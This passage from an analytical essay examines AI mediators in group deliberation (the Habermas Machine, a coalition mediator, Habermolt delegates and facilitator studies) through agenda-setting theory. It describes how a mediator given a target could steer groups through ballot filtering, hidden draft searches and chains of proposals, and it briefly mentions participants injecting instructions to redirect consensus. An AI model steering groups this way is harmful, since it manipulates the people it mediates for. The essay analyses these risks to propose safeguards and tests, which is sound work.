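The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, they preferred the revised winner to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, revisions based on the critiques did better than revisions that ignored them, so people weren't just favoring whatever they saw last. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

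In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest uses ranging from school boards and neighborhood associations to party platforms and international negotiations. They also list problems that must be solved first, including security, privacy and who should run the system. For a group of 1,000, they propose 100 tables of ten people. The machine would find a common statement at each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. Members could check the statements at every level. But Plott and Merlob's experiment showed how much a designer can gain by deciding who sits on which subcommittee, so the mediator should not assign the seats.

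### Choosing what goes on the ballot

The Habermas Machine's elections use the Schulze method to combine rankings of candidate statements. If one statement would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, it wins. Otherwise, the method compares the sizes of the majorities. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't split its vote, so a mediator can't defeat a statement that way.

The mediator can still decide the result by leaving a statement out. In the library committee, a majority prefers draft P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. P therefore wins if R is left out, Q wins if P is left out, and R wins if Q is left out. Whoever removes a draft chooses the winner, even though the members rank the drafts honestly and the count is fair.

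The first ballot also has no default, so a candidate has to beat only the other candidates, not the status quo or the option of issuing no statement. If the library committee's ballot contained only (4,5) and (5,6), all three members would vote for (4,5), although they all prefer (1,1) to it.

A central draft on the ballot can provide the missing protection. Any draft that is more than 2*r* further from the center of the yolk than another draft loses to it. So a draft that beats all the others is at most 2*r* further out than the most central draft on the ballot. One central draft is enough, whoever wrote it, but it has to get through the filter. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the original machine had no special mechanism for producing diverse candidates. It only avoided exact duplicates.

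Errors in predicting votes can also keep a popular draft off the ballot. Suppose the machine must choose between (0,0) and R, which is two extra hours and £1,500 for books. B and C prefer R. But if C has written a short, cautious opinion, the reward model might predict that C wants only £1,000 for books when C actually wants £3,000. A and C would then choose (0,0) in the simulated election, and the committee might never see R. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who express themselves less clearly or don't write in standard English. They suggest showing members the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

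Once there is a first winner, the procedure looks more like the setter model. The choice between the first winner and the revised winner is like one round of that model, with the first winner as the default. Tessler and colleagues note that critique and revision could continue. If each new winner became the next default, the mediator's reach could grow with every round, as an agenda setter's does.

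The Habermas Machine selects the statement it predicts the group will rank highest and has no preferred outcome of its own. An agenda setter with the same two models could instead select the draft it prefers among those predicted to win. Members would see the same kind of ballot in both cases, so they would need to know the selection rule to tell the difference.

### The coalition mediator

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, designed a mediator that builds a majority by merging smaller groups. They intend it for writing shared documents, such as a community's constitution, and assume that it knows every member's ideal point. The process has five steps:

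1. Each member starts as a group of one, with a text at or near their ideal point.
2. The mediator picks a group at random and pairs it with the nearest other group. A setting determines whether it tends to pick groups near the overall average or far from it.
3. It proposes a compromise, which is the average of the two groups' texts, weighted by their sizes.
4. Under the basic voting rule, members of the two groups accept the compromise if it is closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. Those who accept form a new group, and the others stay where they are.
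5. The process stops when one group contains a majority of all the members.

McKelvey's chain cannot form here, because the status quo never changes. The final text must lie in the win set of the status quo, within the limit of *d* + 2*r* for a fixed default. The mediator can still influence which text in the win set the group ends up with by deciding which groups to bring together.

The library committee shows how much this can matter. Suppose the status quo is (1,1), each member starts at their ideal point, and the mediator keeps pairing the same two members until both accept:

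| Pair | Proposals | Final text | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2,0), (1,0) | (1,0) | C |
| A and C | (0,1.5), (0,0.75), (0,1.13) | (0,1.13) | B |
| B and C | (2,1.5), (1,2.25), (1.5,1.88) | (1.5,1.88) | A |

In the first row, only B accepts (2,0), so B's text becomes (2,0). The next compromise between A and B is (1,0), which both accept. Each of the three final texts lies in a different petal of the win set of (1,1). The published mediator would not start by pairing B and C, because each of them is closer to A than to the other, but a mediator with a different pairing rule could.

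When the status quo is bad, the first pairing decides the outcome. If the library would otherwise lose four hours and £4,000, any two members would accept their first compromise. Two out of three is a majority, so the process would end before the third member had voted on anything.

*United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020), whose model Briman and colleagues build on, seeks a proposal that as many members as possible prefer to the status quo. It proves that repeated compromises between two groups always find such a proposal if members have Euclidean preferences and any point can be proposed. The proof requires each new group to be larger than either of the groups it draws members from. Briman and colleagues drop this requirement and stop at the first majority, so their mediator can miss a text with wider support.

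Compromises between two groups can also fail when the issues are yes-or-no questions. Elkind and colleagues give an example with five members and three questions. Three members prefer answering "yes" to only the first question over the status quo of three "no" answers, but no compromise between two groups can bring them together. The mediator would have to bring three groups together at once, and with four questions it may need to bring together five groups.

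The coalition mediator's protection against a chain also depends on members never accepting anything worse than the status quo. In another version, Briman and colleagues let members sometimes accept a worse text out of flexibility or altruism. At one setting, a member accepts a text at distance 1 from their ideal about 48 per cent of the time, even if the status quo is closer. Distance 1 is half the maximum distance between two texts in their simulations. With several such members, the process can end outside the win set.

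The second is that the process runs only once. But if a community adopts a constitution this way and later amends it, the adopted text becomes the status quo, and a mediator aiming for a particular outcome could build a chain of amendments over several years.

Briman and colleagues mention a possible extension in which members compare a compromise with their own group's current text instead of the status quo. If members judged only by distance, this extension would not create a chain like McKelvey's within a single run. Members who reject a compromise keep their old text, whereas the losers in McKelvey's chain have to accept the new default. Members whose group already had their ideal text would never move.

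### When AI delegates write and vote

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. A delegate interviews its user and stores what it learns. It can then join discussions without the user, write an opinion, propose a statement and rank all the proposed statements. The Schulze method selects the current winner. Discussions don't end automatically, but the person who started one can close it.

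Habermolt removes much of the mediator's control, because any delegate can propose a statement and there is no central filter. Low and colleagues compared its method with alternatives in which one AI system writes the candidates and the delegates only rank them. Two AI judges compared each method's statements with a simple AI summary and assessed which represented each user better. Habermolt's statements won 62 per cent of the clear comparisons according to one judge and 93 per cent according to the other. When a central system wrote a varied set of candidates, its statements won 24 and 36 per cent. The test covered only ten discussions. Habermolt's statements had also developed over weeks, so who wrote them may not explain the whole difference.

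Keeping old statements on the ballot also helps. The Schulze method never selects a statement if every voter ranks another one above it. If the library committee had kept (1,1) and all four texts from its chain on one ballot, the last text, (−5.95,2.45), could not have won, because all three members prefer (1,1). It won in the chain because the committee had already discarded (1,1).

When somebody adds a statement late, Habermolt places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegates return to move it. The earlier delegates' initial votes on the statement therefore have nothing to do with its content. The middle position is meant to be neutral, but it can be wrong for every one of them.

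A bigger concern is that the delegates may not represent their users. Opinions they wrote without a new interview were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (identical texts score 1). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without a new interview began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suggest that the language model's own tendencies may be replacing the information it has about the user, though their comparison doesn't prove this.

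If delegates are more alike than their users, the yolk of their ideal points will usually be smaller than the users' yolk, so a mediator would have less room to move the result. But the result would be close to the delegates' center, which might be far from the users'. The company that supplies the language model could therefore influence the outcome more than the mediator does. Users can correct their delegates, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted delegate had ever revised one.

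### Comparison with an agenda setter

The table compares the three systems with the agenda setter of the theory. The column for the coalition mediator assumes the basic voting rule.

| | Agenda setter | Habermas Machine | Coalition mediator | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the drafts? | The setter | The machine | The mediator, starting from members' texts | The delegates |
| Who filters them before a vote? | The setter | The machine, using predicted votes | The mediator, using distance from the weighted average | Nobody |
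| What must a draft beat? | The current default | The other candidates, then the first winner | A fixed status quo | All the other statements |
| What is the voting rule? | Pairwise majority | Rankings, then a pairwise choice | Acceptance by a majority | Rankings |
| Does the default change? | After every successful draft | At most once, at the end | No | There is no default, but the winner can change at any time |
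| Who decides when to stop? | It varies, but often a fixed number of rounds | The designers, in advance | Nobody; the first majority ends it | The person who started the discussion |
| Can members propose drafts? | No | No, only opinions and critiques | Only their starting texts | Yes, through their delegates |

None of the three mediators has all the powers that the setter has in McKelvey's theorem or in Ali and colleagues' theorem. The Habermas Machine comes closest in its control of the drafts, but it revises only once and has no aim of its own. An organization could give it an aim and more revisions just by altering the selection rule, asking for more critiques and letting each winning draft replace the last. Members would still do the same things at each step.

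Briman and colleagues imagine that each group might eventually use its own copy of their mediator. Several groups could then develop proposals independently, and no single mediator would decide which groups meet.

### What AI changes in the theory's premises

AI can predict votes from ordinary writing, which makes it more realistic to assume that a setter knows what the voters want. The predictions can be rough. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to turn each opinion into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measured where it lay between "agree" and "disagree". This measure explained about 41 per cent of the variation in participants' reported positions.

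That figure describes the agree-disagree measure, not the reward model, which the researchers trained on people's rankings. This small, specialized model predicted better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model that had only been given instructions. Both models are now old, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current system could predict votes, but it does suggest that a record of a group's past choices is useful to a mediator. A group that wanted to limit the mediator's knowledge could have it delete that record after each decision.

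An AI mediator can also search for drafts without using up rounds. It can reject 31 drafts in a simulated election without members learning what it tried, whereas they see a human setter's failed proposals. If its predictions are good, the mediator can find texts that pass narrowly and suit its purpose. Showing members a random sample of the rejected drafts would let them check whether the simulated election is removing options they would have liked.

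In the coalition mediator's simulations, even a modest search reduced the number of proposals needed to reach a majority. The members' ideal texts were short sentences about global warming written by GPT-3.5. When the mediator generated ten possible compromises with GPT-3.5 and chose the one nearest the weighted average, it needed 4.8 proposals on average. It needed 7.5 when it generated only one compromise each time, and 41.8 when it used random sentences. No humans voted, so the results don't show that people would accept the sentences.

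The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. But members still have to read and rank statements and write critiques, so a question takes about 15 minutes. Members' time therefore limits the number of rounds more than drafting speed does. AI delegates remove this limit because they can vote repeatedly while their users are away.

Habermolt's present delegates only rank statements, but delegates could help members resist a mediator. A computer could easily look ahead through an agenda too long for most people to work through. Delegates on Habermolt can also read all the opinions in a discussion, which would help them predict one another's votes. But even delegates that looked ahead perfectly would rarely stop a mediator that had real-time agenda control over three or more issues and enough rounds.

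### How many issues does a text contain?

Ali and colleagues' theorem requires at least three issues, so it matters whether differences between texts work like separate issues. Briman and colleagues represent each sentence by an embedding of 512 numbers, but these dimensions may not all work like separate issues, because a sentence's embedding also reflects its style and choice of words, which may not matter to anyone. They assume that people prefer texts whose embeddings are closer to that of their ideal text, and note that this may not always be true.

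Even if it is true, a small group cannot disagree in 512 independent ways. Three ideal points lie in a plane, and five lie in a space of at most four dimensions. Any change at right angles to that space moves a text further from every member's ideal. Four dimensions are still more than the theorem needs, so the mediator could have its full power over a group of five.

The Habermas Machine experiments offer some evidence that the agree-disagree dimension alone does not explain people's choices. In groups that disagreed at first, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If members cared only about the agree-disagree dimension, most of the majority should have preferred the first statement, which was closer to their side. But about two-thirds of participants across the main experiments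 preferred the revised one.

The revision may have offered the majority something on another issue, such as an exception or a condition. It may also have been better written, or people may have liked seeing a response to their critiques. Only in the first case does the mediator have more issues to trade. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking members to rank statements that differ in only one condition.

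How many opportunities the mediator has also depends on the kind of text. A budget or a contract contains many numbers, so it allows the small trades that Ali and colleagues' proof relies on. A one-sentence statement of principle allows far fewer, because even a small change in wording can reverse its meaning.

### Critics and the designers' replies

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández criticizes the Habermas Machine's control over the agenda. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from examples, and the designers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández argues that this violates the political theorist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. He concedes that choosing the questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that a group could use it to discuss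 its own questions. Even then, the machine would still choose the candidate answers.

He also objects that members act on only four occasions, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, always in private. The final choice between the two winners is a fifth occasion, but members still have no chance to argue with one another. They also cannot agree among themselves to reject a draft, which matters for agenda power. Tessler and colleagues reply that private participation reduces social pressure and can make people more willing to say what they think. They accept that it may lose some of the trust and empathy that people build when they meet.

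A third objection is that the process cannot end without an agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, expects people to be open to agreement but doesn't treat it as the necessary result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Volpe. The designers answer that a statement can record disagreement, for example that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They also say that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can reject.

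The experiments gave groups no formal way to reject every statement. Participants could give a statement a low rating, but each ranking still produced a winner, and in the last question they could only choose between two winners. Including "no statement" in both the first ranking and the final choice would let a majority refuse both. If the statement would change an existing policy, the ballot should include that policy too, so that members don't have to choose between a new text and nothing.

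## What AI facilitators have been shown to change

In most experiments on AI in live groups, the AI is a facilitator that joins the group's chat, summarizes it and asks questions. A facilitator might change what members want, what they discuss or which options they vote on. Only control over the options is agenda power in the theory's sense. Many experiments mix these influences, so when a group's decision changes, it is unclear which of them caused it.

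The clearest evidence that AI can change what people want comes from one-to-one conversations. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told chatbots to promote a presidential candidate, then measured changes in voters' opinions and voting intentions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with language models. They propose judging such influence against how opinions change in deliberative polls.

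A facilitator can also affect the discussion itself. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, tested AI facilitators in three-person discussions, negotiations and charity choices. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction with a facilitator that had learned its rules from earlier conversations than with facilitators that followed hand-written instructions. Every group had a facilitator, so the study cannot show whether having one changes what groups decide.

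### Dividing a charity budget

The best evidence that a facilitator can unintentionally shift a group's decision comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three helped divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members saw three of the charities, privately chose a percentage split, discussed it for five minutes and privately chose again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final splits. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on the donations.

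One study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, each given the same short instructions. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini. It compared a facilitator that summarized the discussion, one that stepped in when it detected problems such as hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the facilitator that summarized and 26.4 with the one that looked for problems. Agreement had little room to rise further, since the median score after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100.

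Even so, the Global Fund for Women's average share of the money was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarizing facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points lower with the other facilitator. Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering", but they did not plan the study around it and describe the analysis as exploratory.

They report no correction for testing many charities at once. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. Both results for the Global Fund for Women have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant. But if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the evidence, because people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers. The comparison also uses final splits rather than changes from members' initial splits, so chance differences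 in initial preferences may have contributed to the results.

Facilitators raised some charities' shares and lowered others, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a goal. The shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more. Gemini seemed to raise the share of an animal welfare charity in the first study, but that study had no unfacilitated groups, so the comparison relies on groups from the second.

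Parisi and colleagues think that facilitators gave unusual suggestions more weight by repeating them. In one discussion, a member suggested 40 per cent for each of two animal charities and 20 per cent for orphans. Another had chosen 50 per cent for each animal charity but offered to change. After the first member said that 50 per cent each would also be fine, the facilitator proposed that split, which left nothing for the orphans, and asked the members one by one whether they agreed. They all did. The members already favored animals, so they might have chosen this split anyway.

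In another transcript, GPT-5 mini acted more like a mediator. It opened with three splits of its own, and two members chose one of them at some point. It then averaged the members' numbers and asked them to "accept" the result, producing four drafts before time ran out. It influenced which options the group considered, but no majority vote could make a draft the new default, and the members' private splits determined the outcome whether or not they had accepted anything.

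According to the paper's abstract, participants reported greater trust in the process when they had a facilitator, but the study's questionnaire had no question about trust. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator, and participants felt about equally well heard. They did prefer the facilitated discussions when they compared the rounds afterwards. Many said that the facilitator had included everyone, although it had not made participation more equal. A group's approval of its mediator is therefore poor evidence that the mediator has not affected the result.

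### Groups with a right answer to find

In a hidden-profile experiment, each group member has only some of the facts, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five decision-makers ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sports event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator.

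Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than unfacilitated groups, out of a possible 30. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of the facilitated groups, compared with 39 per cent of the unfacilitated ones. But the facilitated groups did not choose the best city more often; 23 per cent did, compared with 31 per cent of unfacilitated groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the facilitated groups had added up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city.

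Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator, GPT-5, had no information about the candidates' qualities. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 26 of the 46 where it wrote to the whole group, and 26 of the 46 where it wrote to each member privately.

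The tasks may explain much of the difference. In the city experiment, every member's own facts favored the same inferior city, so the group began with a majority for the wrong answer. In the hiring experiment, each member's facts favored a different candidate. The facilitators, models and group sizes also differed.

The hiring result also counts only unanimous choices, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more agreement rather than better judgment. Private facilitation raised the success rate without significantly increasing how much private information members shared about the best candidate.

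Success in these tasks is weak evidence that a facilitator can help people who disagree about values. The experimenters told the hiring groups that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional qualities. Once members had all the facts, they had no reason to disagree, and no other candidate could have won a majority. The library committee's members already know all the relevant facts and still want different things. There is no correct number of opening hours for them to discover, and a facilitator that makes unanimity more likely might just get them to accept its own draft. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

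When members' interests or status differ, adding another view to the discussion may not change the decision. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups an AI argued against the emerging majority, and in others it passed on the junior member's views. Decisions followed the seniors' preferences in 80 per cent of cases overall, and neither kind of help changed the outcomes.

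### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test the theory directly, with people or simulated voters. Such a test would need an AI that drafts successive proposals towards a set target and a majority vote on each one. The nearest studies lack at least one of these elements:

- In *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents amend their shared rules by simple majority, but every agent can propose amendments, so nobody controls the agenda.
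- Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, has an AI mediator draft statements over five rounds for simulated Swiss lawmakers. Their ratings, not majority votes against a default, decide which statements they adopt, and the mediator has no target.
- Briman and colleagues measured how many proposals their mediator needed to form a majority, not whether it could lead that majority to a chosen text.

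Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks in which a participant puts instructions in their text to redirect the group's consensus. A mediator with no aim of its own could therefore end up pursuing a member's aim.

### How to test the theory

The library committee would be enough for a first experiment. Three participants would play A, B and C, and each would earn more the closer the final text was to their ideal point. The default would be (0,0), meaning no change. The researchers would give the AI mediator the members' ideal points and three rounds to reach a target of (−3,−3), which means three fewer hours and £3,000 less for books. All three members prefer the default to this target.

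If the members are myopic, the mediator can reach its target exactly. B and C pass (2.8,3.7), A and B replace it with (2.8,−3.5), and A and C then accept (−3,−3). Each draft is better for its supporters than the text it replaces by at least 0.1 units (£100 or six minutes a week), so the path doesn't depend on differences too small to notice. If the members look ahead, B and C reject the first draft and the mediator makes no progress.

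The researchers should therefore vary what members know. In some groups, members would see only their own earnings from each text, which would make looking ahead almost impossible. In others, they would also see everyone else's earnings, the mediator's target and the number of rounds left. If the theory is right and informed members do look ahead, the less informed groups should end at the target and the better informed groups at the default.

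The experiment should also vary the number of issues, the number of rounds and the rules for the default and the agenda. A third issue could be money for computers, which only B and C want, as in the earlier example. The table shows the predicted distance between the final text and the mediator's target under each set of rules. The default is 4.24 units from the target.

| Members and rules | Two issues, three rounds | Three issues, three rounds | Three issues, seven rounds |
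|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic members; each successful draft becomes the default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Members look ahead; the mediator announces all drafts in advance | 3.62 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Members look ahead; the mediator chooses each draft after the last vote | 4.24 | 3.01 | 2.34 |
| Either kind of member; a final vote against the original default | 4.24 | 3.82 | 3.82 |

The two middle rows would test the result of Ali and colleagues on real-time agenda control. With two issues, announcing the drafts helps the mediator because it can then commit to a threat, but with three issues and at least three rounds, the mediator gains more from being free to choose. People's tendency to go along with an AI would hardly explain this reversal. The predicted difference is small with three rounds, so seven would give a clearer test.

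To isolate agenda power, an experiment should start with a mediator that presents its drafts as numbers, without arguments, and members who cannot talk. Other groups could then use a chat, or have a mediator that argues for its drafts, to show how much discussion and persuasion add. Fixed payments would keep members' interests the same throughout. A later experiment on real opinions would have to ask members what they want before and after the votes, because their wishes could change.

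The researchers should also randomly assign the mediator different targets in different groups, and include a drafter with no target. If the final texts follow the targets, the mediator is steering the groups. Choosing the targets in advance would avoid the main weakness of the charity analysis, which looked for shifts in any direction across nine charities.

The limits based on the yolk are another standard for judging the results, and they also apply to other committees. In the two-issue library experiment, the final text should be within 7.41 units of the yolk's center after three rounds with myopic members and a changing default, within 5.41 with an announced list and members who look ahead, and within 3.41 with a final vote against the original default. A result beyond the relevant limit would mean that members had made mistakes or cared about something other than their payments, because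 agenda power alone could not explain it. Repeating the experiment with 21 members spread around a common center would test whether a small yolk protects larger groups, as the theory predicts.

Simulating voters would be an easy way to find faults in the design. But voters that follow a formula would only confirm the theory's arithmetic, and language models playing the members might not vote as people do. For experiments with people, researchers could use the software that Alsobay and colleagues have released for live groups with an AI participant. They would mainly have to add the votes, the changing default and a mediator with a target.
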